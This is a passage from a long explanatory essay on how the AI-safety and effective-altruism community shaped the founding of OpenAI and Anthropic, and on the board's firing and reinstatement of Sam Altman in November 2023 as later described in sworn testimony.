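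In 2021 he went further on Twitter and said that OpenAI's launch had trashed humanity's chances of survival. He wrote that the net impact of each participant's life was their contribution to that harm, "plus a rounding error". He also blamed the launch for destroying a nascent spirit of cooperation among people working on AI. In a LessWrong discussion of the remark, *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, his own readers weren't sure what cooperation he meant. One asked whether OpenAI had stopped safety researchers from talking to each other. Another answered that OpenAI had made a race more likely, which would make it hard for anyone to slow down near the end.

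### What Altman said about Yudkowsky

In a post on 3 February 2023, reproduced in the AI newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

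People often cite the post as a confession or a compliment, but the context suggests some mischief. Two months earlier Yudkowsky had more or less accused Altman and his peers of bringing about the end of the human race, and Smoking Robot took the post as Altman's retort. Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might someday "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize", and *Open AI Dangerous Technology* notes that one can read this as trolling. But Altman explained that he thought it was safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, so by his reasoning someone who had sped up its arrival might have helped. Yudkowsky thinks the opposite, so to him the same words amounted to an accusation.

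Altman's claim that nobody did more than Yudkowsky is an opinion, and it is hard to believe of anyone who didn't build the systems. His claim about DeepMind is better supported, since Metz and colleagues independently report the introduction to Thiel. Altman witnessed OpenAI's founding directly, but he was also needling a critic, and Metz and colleagues treat Musk's quarrel with Page and his loss of DeepMind as decisive. Perhaps Yudkowsky was critical in the sense that he had persuaded people that AGI was possible and enormously important. They ignored his warnings about what not to do about it.

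### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

The effective altruists became involved with OpenAI after its launch and on friendlier terms. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant, to be paid at $10 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states that the grant was not an investment and brought no equity. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week, encourage alignment research and press for serious analysis of future policy problems.

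Open Philanthropy expected much more benefit from this partnership than from what the money paid for. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, a lab at the front of the field would have far more influence than an organisation that only studied risks, so it wanted to be close to such a lab. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but by 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

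Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. That October, MIRI received one eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017). Hoffman argued that if $30 million wasn't much to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else from the deal, most obviously an endorsement that let safety-minded people regard working there as respectable. Open Philanthropy partly agreed, since it hoped its involvement would make safety research more legitimate and improve the careers open to people who wanted to do it. Such legitimacy is useful to a lab that is trying to hire.

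In an EA Forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had discussed the grant with Karnofsky put effectively no weight on the idea that OpenAI would have failed to start without it. OpenAI had already existed for more than a year by the time of the grant. The commenter thought that without it, OpenAI would probably have had to raise money sooner and create its for-profit company before 2019. If so, the grant kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit for slightly longer, which is rather different from the effect critics have in mind.

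Another participant compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. OpenAI later said that its nonprofit had received only about $130 million in donations altogether, nearly a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. On the urn's invented odds, the chance of at least one success is 63% with a hundred draws and 73% with the thirty more that the grant would buy. If OpenAI had received the full $1 billion in pledges its founders had announced, success would have been almost certain and the grant would hardly have mattered. The commenter who had spoken to Karnofsky thought this was a bad analogy, because investors also fund labs that have a good story or show small signs of progress, and a lab with OpenAI's staff could probably have found another donor. That seems right, but the grant was a bigger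 part of the early budget than the $1 billion in pledges suggests.

The board seat had more lasting consequences. Tasha McCauley, a technology executive with ties to effective altruism, became a director in 2018. Karnofsky left in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded a competitor. Helen Toner joined the same year. She had worked for Open Philanthropy before moving to a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy had paid to establish. Neither woman represented Open Philanthropy, but both came from the community it funded, and both were still on the board when it fired Altman in November 2023.

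### Anthropic and the second departure

Musk failed to take control of OpenAI and announced in February 2018 that he was leaving. His departure left OpenAI short of money, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit company beneath the nonprofit and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, who was leading the work on the language model GPT-3, thought the deal was pushing OpenAI in a commercial direction. Five people familiar with the matter told Metz and colleagues that he and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out, and left when that failed. Amodei has since denied that he left because of the Microsoft deal, and says it made more sense to pursue his own vision of how to run a lab than to argue with someone else's. In both accounts, the group didn't trust Altman's leadership enough to stay.

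In 2021 about fifteen engineers and scientists started Anthropic, with the aim of building AI under much tighter controls. Three of the community's largest donors, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, invested in it within about a year. Tallinn led the first round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part, as did Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, in 2022. By the time Amazon and Google committed $4 billion and $2 billion in 2023, Anthropic no longer depended on the community's money.

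These investors could reasonably think they were adding safety to a race that was already under way. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that if there is going to be a headlong rush toward AGI, at least one of the runners should care about alignment. But a careful company is still a competitor. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, to avoid adding to the pressure on other companies. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's leaders heard that November that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and hurried to release their own, ChatGPT. Although Anthropic did hold back, the rumour of its product may have been enough to start the rush it was trying to avoid.

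### What would have happened anyway

The best defence of the community is that the companies competing for AI researchers in 2012 did not need Yudkowsky to tell them that AI was important. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor in Toronto, and two graduate students published a paper on a neural network that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy. The community had no part in this work. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered the three researchers $12 million to join it. Hinton realised they might be worth more and held an auction, with Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind as the bidders. DeepMind dropped out early, and Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he and his students wanted to work for Google. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

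On this view, the community got involved shortly before investment in AI surged and had little effect on how much was invested. One participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* thought the race had long been out of control, and asked whether GPT-3 in 2020 was a different kind of escalation from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Another suggested that OpenAI's early start might have helped. DeepMind had far more resources, so if it had been the first to discover how well large language models worked, it could have scaled them up faster, leaving everyone less time between seeing what AGI would look like and having it.

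Google had the researchers, the chips and the transformer, but it seems to have lacked OpenAI's conviction and a reason to rush. Around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much a model would improve simply by getting bigger, and the review of Mallaby's book says that it fell behind for a while as a result. Hassabis and his colleagues had looked down on OpenAI's approach as brute force. Outside DeepMind, Bill Gates told Altman in 2022 that he doubted large language models could work, and said he would stay sceptical until one passed an advanced high-school biology test. Five months later GPT-4 got 59 of 60 questions right. After ChatGPT came out, Google hurried to release a chatbot of its own.

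The strongest evidence for the charge concerns people more than grants. Amodei, who led the work on GPT-3, was an adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its director. Several of the researchers who measured how performance grows with scale later founded Anthropic with him. Those results were public, and another participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that they drew new companies and then more investment into the field, speeding up what would presumably have happened anyway. The founding of Anthropic also meant there were two leading labs to coordinate where there might have been one. Still, Amodei had first noticed the benefits of scale in an ordinary industrial job, working on speech recognition at Baidu. He would quite possibly have made the same bet on scale at Google, though with more sceptical managers and less freedom to spend.

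In an interview quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Karnofsky acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world because it contributed to AI's progress and the hype around it. He agreed that, all else being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. He said Open Philanthropy had bought the seat for a few years to help with governance at a crucial early time.

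There is much better evidence that the community changed which labs led the pursuit of AGI than that nobody would have pursued it otherwise. Without the community, DeepMind might have struggled to find its first investor, OpenAI might not have existed, and Anthropic would have lacked both its founders' shared purpose and much of its early capital. But Torres's claim that we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI at all without these ideologies is hard to reconcile with the 2012 auction, after which several of the world's richest companies were competing for the same few researchers. The community probably sped up the work by a few years, which is a lot to people who, like Yudkowsky, think alignment research is short of time.

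How much of this is Yudkowsky's fault is a separate question. He opposed OpenAI from the start, and Thiel, Musk and Altman were never strictly his followers. But he spent years telling ambitious people that whoever built superintelligence would decide the future of the world, and it isn't surprising that some of them wanted to build it themselves.

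## The firing of Sam Altman in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's board had the formal power to overrule the company's managers. The directors ran a charity, owed nothing to investors and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. They dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, but within five days he was back and three of the four directors who had voted against him had lost their seats. Sworn testimony, most of it from a trial in 2026, now shows fairly clearly why the directors acted and how poorly they had prepared.

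### Why four votes were enough

When OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019, it left the nonprofit's board in charge. OpenAI (2019) called the company "capped-profit". Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

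According to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of the board add or remove members. The majority could act without warning or a formal meeting if its members consented in writing. Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion but had no board seat. The board would also decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, which mattered a great deal to Microsoft because its licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI.

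By November 2023 the board had shrunk from nine directors to six, after the departures of the investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who both had ties to effective altruism. Sutskever and the three outsiders now formed a majority, though they would have been one vote short on a board of nine. In the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, the former Yahoo chief Marissa Mayer comments that most companies of OpenAI's size have eight to fifteen directors, with more experience.

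In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

Microsoft had leverage over OpenAI regardless of who legally controlled it, because OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers. Fortune (2023) called the ability to withhold them an even bigger trump card than Microsoft's money. Microsoft may also have had more formal power than the public description suggested. OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help that rival instead. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026, describes notes in which Dario Amodei recorded discovering, as the 2019 deal closed, that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a rival.

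### From dismissal to return

At about noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, Altman learned on a video call that he had been fired. Sutskever then called Brockman, who would lose his board seat and the chairmanship but could stay on as president. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and the board expected a "seamless transition".

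Accounts differ on whether Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard the news a few minutes before Altman or one minute before the public. Either way, he had no time to object. Brockman and three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, resigned within hours. At a staff meeting, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover. An internal memo quoted by Fortune (2023) attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communications", not malfeasance, but employees still had no specific reason for it.

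On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign and let him back, but missed the deadline. They also talked briefly with Anthropic about a merger. When executives warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. According to *The New Yorker*, Altman was meanwhile at home in San Francisco, planning his return with the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb head Brian Chesky.

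Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, wanted to rehire them both, and she and other executives pushed for new directors. The board looked for another chief executive instead. Two technology executives reportedly turned down the job before Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, accepted. Dozens of employees then announced they were leaving.

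On Monday Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team, and offered to match the pay of OpenAI employees who joined them. This made it much easier for staff to threaten to leave, since they could go together and continue similar work. Of OpenAI's 770 employees, 745 signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

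That is about 97% of the staff, but some signed for reasons other than approval of Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later told a jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Sutskever testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction. Many employees also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of shares at an $86 billion valuation.

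The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday 21 November. (The news came late in the evening in California, so many accounts date Altman's return to 22 November.) Altman returned as chief executive under a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive. The other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only member who stayed on from the old board. Altman and Brockman didn't get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. When the new board formally took over on 29 November, Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on it.

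### Sutskever's 52 pages

The main document behind the dismissal is a memo that Sutskever wrote for the three outside directors. He had discussed his concerns with them, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

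On the first page of the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Under oath, he said he had thought termination was appropriate. His examples were mostly about management. Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Before leaving to found Anthropic, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman had neither agreed nor refused. Sutskever also accused Altman of subtly retaliating against Murati after she gave him critical feedback.

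Sutskever said in the deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, though he rejected the word "planning" because removal hadn't seemed feasible. He went a little further in his trial testimony in May 2026, saying he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also had a possible grievance, since Altman had reduced his role in October 2023, but that can't explain doubts that were already at least a year old in November.

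Reports of the memo's length differ. Lawyers and Sutskever treated it as a 52-page document, whereas *The New Yorker* described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled from messages, documents and photos. The magazine most likely counted more than one document. Sutskever testified that he also sent the board a similar memo he had written about Brockman. If that memo was about 18 pages long, the two together would account for the larger figure. This is only an inference, because nobody has published the Brockman memo.

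### What Toner and Murati said under oath

The outside directors had their own reasons for firing Altman. In video testimony reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), Toner said that Sutskever's decision to confide in her was a starting point. She described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a longer version of her answer, in which she also mentioned his "manipulation of board processes" and concerns that two of his senior managers had raised.

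The release of ChatGPT is a concrete example of the complaint about oversight. Toner said she first heard about the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports a similar account from Zilis, who recalled that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication to directors. Zilis isn't a neutral witness, because she now works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, and Musk was suing Altman. But she and Toner had little else in common. In May 2024, speaking publicly and not under oath, Toner had also said that Altman hid his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

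Murati's evidence matters most because she described events she had witnessed. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided one new model didn't need this review. She then asked Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her conclusion that what the two men were saying was "not the same thing". Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling her the truth. The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, since Sutskever's memo covers what seems to be the same dispute.

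Murati nevertheless wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. She testified that he had created chaos and deceived her at times, but also that his dismissal put OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and she pressed the directors to justify it more fully. But their best evidence had come from her, so explaining the dismissal to the staff in detail would probably have exposed her as the source while she was running the company and trying to bring Altman back.

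Altman denied being dishonest, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He could reasonably object that executives in any fast-growing company hear different things from their chief executive and resent it. That might explain the quarrels over who ran research. It answers Murati's story less well, because her story concerns a specific statement that she checked with the lawyer whose department had supposedly made the decision.

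### What nobody checked

Sutskever checked much less. His memo included a claim that Altman had lost his earlier job at Y Combinator for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and he never asked Lightcap. Murati also told him that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and he didn't ask Brockman about it. When asked why not, he said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati.

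He had been no more careful about the safety review. He hadn't spoken to Kwon, didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, and realised in hindsight that he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed one. His memo had named colleagues the directors might want to interview, but he didn't know of any discussion among the directors about interviewing them. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

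Most of the memo was therefore Sutskever's account of Murati's complaints. The complaints may still have been true. Murati later repeated several of the central ones under penalty of perjury, and Sutskever had little financial reason to exaggerate them in court, because his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial and evidence that its chief executive lied could only reduce that value. But in November 2023 the directors had not done the interviews from which they would have learned which claims would hold up when challenged, and that Murati, their main source, didn't want Altman to go.

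Sutskever also said that the process was rushed, and he blamed the board's inexperience. He hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way. He badly misjudged them despite working with them every day, and the outside directors, who visited mainly for board meetings, had even less chance of predicting the revolt. Neither the company's largest investor nor its senior managers had agreed to support the decision before the directors announced it.

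### An inquiry without a published report

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate the firing. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman. They also confirmed that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected his removal to ease the company's management problems and hadn't foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI.

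WilmerHale's best-known finding is that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is narrower than an acquittal, though people sometimes treat it as one. A board can have good grounds to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, and WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. It accepted that their public statement gave their real reasons, meaning that they did fire him because they thought he wasn't candid with them. The summary doesn't settle whether they were right.

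WilmerHale also concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This can be reconciled with Murati's evidence about the safety review if the directors cared about that episode mainly as an example of Altman saying something untrue, and not because they thought the model was dangerous.

Outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed any of this. *The New Yorker* found that the inquiry produced no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved in the inquiry disputed this. Taylor and Summers had joined the board through the deal that restored Altman, and a finding against him could have restarted the crisis. These circumstances are a good reason to want a written record, especially of what Kwon told the investigators,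 but they don't prove bias, and Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the two directors' independence.

The trial in *Musk v. Altman* didn't settle the matter either. Musk had sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. He wanted $150 billion paid to OpenAI's charity, and Altman and Brockman removed. The jurors heard a great deal about Altman's honesty. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that this included a former director's recorded testimony about a "toxic culture of lying". On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, so the verdict didn't depend on whether the jurors believed what they had heard about Altman.

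### What the firing cost OpenAI

For a few days the commercial danger was serious. Some investors considered writing their OpenAI shares down to zero, Thrive's purchase of shares at an $86 billion valuation was in doubt, and more than a hundred OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic. OpenAI also postponed opening its chatbot store. Almost all of this damage was temporary. The share purchase went ahead after Altman returned, and in Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman told staff that the company hadn't lost a single employee or customer. By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, roughly ten times its valuation in the threatened sale.

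Critics who say the board nearly destroyed OpenAI are right that the organisation could have emptied out within days. However, most of the researchers would have kept working, at Microsoft and under Altman, though AI development might have slowed for some months while they moved. The directors would have lost a lab controlled by a charity and any chance to influence the work. That would have been about the worst possible result for a board whose purpose was to keep investors from controlling AGI.

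The people who had wanted more oversight suffered most of the lasting losses. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 alongside three new directors, whose experience included running the Gates Foundation, Sony's American business and the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board also adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These were sensible reforms, but by April 2026, according to Tech Brew, Altman's allies filled the board that was supposed to be able to fire him, and insiders said the charter no longer guided the company's behaviour.

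Safety staff left too. Sutskever resigned in May 2024 and started a company called Safe Superintelligence, saying that his new vision was better suited to a new company. Murati also left that year. Campbell testified that OpenAI eliminated both of its teams working on long-term AI safety, and that about half of her team left the company rather than take other jobs there. The failed dismissal probably made things worse for such people by removing their most senior ally, but it can't be the only cause. According to book excerpts described in Fortune (2025), the success of ChatGPT had already set off a rush of investment that Sutskever could no longer control.

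Investors got better terms. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* explains that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company became a more conventional business with no cap on profits. OpenAI's computing costs might have forced it to accept this anyway, but investors who had watched the events of November 2023 would not have wanted to invest on the old terms.

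OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after reaching an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received 27%. OpenAI's chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit remained in control. Its directors therefore still have formal authority over the business, but if they tried to replace a popular chief executive, they would face the same problem as last time, because the staff can leave and other companies are eager to hire them.

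## Whether the community's ideas caused the OpenAI crisis

Before the crisis at OpenAI was over, several investors and journalists had blamed it on effective altruism. The directors had said only that Altman hadn't been candid with them and had given no examples, so outsiders looked for a motive in the directors' backgrounds. Two of the directors had long-standing ties to a movement whose members worry about AI killing everyone.

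### The accusation in November 2023

Vinod Khosla, who calls himself OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" could have set AI back. He thought AI could provide free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) quotes him showing little interest in OpenAI's governance at a conference the week before. He said that people get hung up on structure, and that if you're talking about changing the world, "who freaking cares?"

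Semafor's journalists made a more detailed case. They wrote that three of the six directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, had deep ties to effective altruism, and that a fourth, Sutskever, held views generally sympathetic to it. They complained mostly about insularity. An early report had suggested that the board took no advice from lawyers or communications staff before firing Altman, and the journalists concluded that effective altruists seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms".

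The Daily Beast opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* went furthest, arguing that a "tiny group of doomsayers hijacked OpenAI" and that the complaint about candour was a pretext, because an OpenAI executive had ruled out malfeasance. It also pointed to the board's choice of interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had said two months earlier that he would like to cut the pace of AI development from a ten to about a two.

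Roberts (2023) was more careful, writing in Fortune, in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed. He also quoted Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who made his criticism conditional, saying that if this was really an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had just "torched $80B of value". ("Decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down.) None of the accusers had seen Sutskever's memo or heard any testimony.

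Critics argue that the directors came from the community, that its beliefs led them to fire Altman, and that firing him put OpenAI's survival at risk. They conclude that the outcome discredits the whole strategy of governing labs from the inside.

### Two of the four votes

Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and spoken at the movement's conferences. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions, and earlier in 2023 William MacAskill had named her among the movement's "senior figures". Both women were also on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the Oxford institute that Nick Bostrom founded. Yet OpenAI had told a journalist that September that none of its directors were effective altruists. It said their contact with the movement was largely about AI safety, which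 is hard to reconcile with McCauley's position at Effective Ventures.

The case for including D'Angelo is much weaker. He had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana, and Semafor added that he had voiced similar concerns about AI. The writer Garrison Lovely examined D'Angelo's ties to the movement in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, published the next day. None of the long-time effective altruists he asked thought D'Angelo was one. On the movement's main forum, Lovely found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. Counting mentions is a crude test, but someone with deep ties to a movement that writes so much online would probably have been mentioned at least once.

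Sutskever feared AI. He had once commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI and set it on fire in front of colleagues. But Lovely pointed out that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking also worried about superintelligent machines, and nobody calls them effective altruists. If fear of extinction made someone an effective altruist, Altman would be one too, because he had voiced the same fear. That fear alone therefore can't explain why the board fired him.

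Two of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, Toner and McCauley, were effective altruists. On a board of six, neither they nor the other two, Sutskever and D'Angelo, could have dismissed him alone. Sutskever had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Toner and McCauley were not, perhaps partly because their movement had its own funders and institutions and they didn't depend on Altman for their careers. Their independence may have been the community's most important contribution to the firing, though plenty of outsiders with no views on superintelligence could have been just as independent.

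No evidence has emerged that Yudkowsky or MIRI took part in the decision. In early 2024 a member of the effective altruism movement asked in a LessWrong post, *What evidence is there for (or against) theories*, whether anyone could show that other influential people in or around the movement had directed the board. The member thought there were still major holes in the story but offered no evidence of outside direction. The testimony since then has concerned the directors, OpenAI's executives, Microsoft and Anthropic. Yudkowsky is therefore connected to the decision only distantly, through having helped persuade the movement's funders that AI was dangerous. He had opposed OpenAI from its launch, and by 2023 he thought only a worldwide halt would help, which a board can't order.

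### Dishonesty and higher stakes

The complaints that led to the vote were about honesty and management, and they came first from Sutskever and Mira Murati, who were trying to run the company with Altman. Toner has given the same explanation ever since. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner told the Wall Street Journal the firing was about a lack of trust, not about AI safety. She also wrote on X that the directors had not acted out of a desire to slow OpenAI's work.

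Toner was more specific in a May 2024 interview, described in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She rejected a popular theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board. She said Altman had an innocent explanation for each episode, but after years of this, all four directors decided that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

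Toner is defending her own decision, but Shear had less reason to protect the old board. On the day he became interim chief executive, Shear (2023) posted that he had checked the directors' reasoning before accepting the job. They "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", he wrote, and he wasn't "crazy enough" to take the job without their support for commercialising OpenAI's models. His post makes it harder to treat his appointment as proof of a plot to slow AI down. Some LessWrong readers thought the word "specific" left room for a more general worry about safety. They may have been right, although Shear added that the real reason was "completely different". He also reportedly threatened to resign unless the directors explained themselves, so he may have known little when he wrote the post.

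The best evidence that the community's beliefs played a part is McCauley's video deposition, which jurors saw in *Musk v. Altman* (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She listed the board's concerns as Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and the worries of senior managers. But she also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the business, at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher" for AI safety.

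McCauley's evidence may reconcile the two stories. Suppose Altman misled his directors about as often as many successful founders mislead theirs. The directors of a software company might tolerate this while the company grew. A director who expects the company to build something that could kill people, and who relies on the chief executive to tell her about it, has much less reason to tolerate it. Her complaint is still about honesty, but her beliefs about AI make dishonesty more serious.

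The worse Altman's conduct was, the less those beliefs are needed to explain his firing. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, expects history to show that Altman was "no more flawed than anyone". If he is right, the directors must have been unusual in some way to fire him, and their fears about AI would be an obvious candidate. If Murati's testimony about the safety review is accurate, Altman's conduct explains more of the decision. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that no nonprofit board could accept a chief executive releasing a model without review and falsely saying that it didn't need one, even if the model proved safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming their version of the facts. Still, his argument was about the ordinary duties of a charity's directors and had nothing to do with effective altruism.

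Schizer also called the safety of AI a core part of OpenAI's mission. The founders had written that mission before Toner or McCauley joined the board, partly out of fears the community had spread. A director therefore didn't need any outside doctrine to think that safety was the board's responsibility.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, took Sutskever's deposition in 2025 as proof that the firing was about "ordinary business issues". He thinks Altman's side scapegoated effective altruism to hide Altman's misdeeds and remove anyone who might obstruct commercialisation. Mowshowitz belongs to the rationalist scene and has an interest in clearing it, but the sworn evidence supports him on where the complaints began. It gives weaker support to his claim that the scapegoating was deliberate. Khosla and Armstrong could easily have believed what they wrote, given how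 little the board had told anyone.

### A paper that praised Anthropic

In October 2023, a few weeks before the firing, Toner and two colleagues published a paper at CSET, the Georgetown research centre where she worked. It was written for policymakers and covered how governments and companies can show what they intend to do with AI and judge what others intend. It focused on costly signals, which are actions that make a promise believable because someone who didn't mean it would lose too much by taking them.

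One example was Anthropic, which had held Claude back until another company released a similarly capable product, giving up an early start in the market. The paper treated this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged elsewhere. The paper also listed criticisms of OpenAI over copyright, data labelers' working conditions, and how easily users got around its safety controls.

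Toner's paper is reasonable evidence that she shared the community's dislike of a race and thought a rival had behaved better. It was an odd thing for a director to publish about her own company. Sutskever said in his deposition that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate", though he remembered only that it praised Anthropic, not what it had criticised. He had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point he supported her leaving. Weeks later he and Toner voted together to fire Altman, which makes it hard to see the four directors as an ideological bloc.

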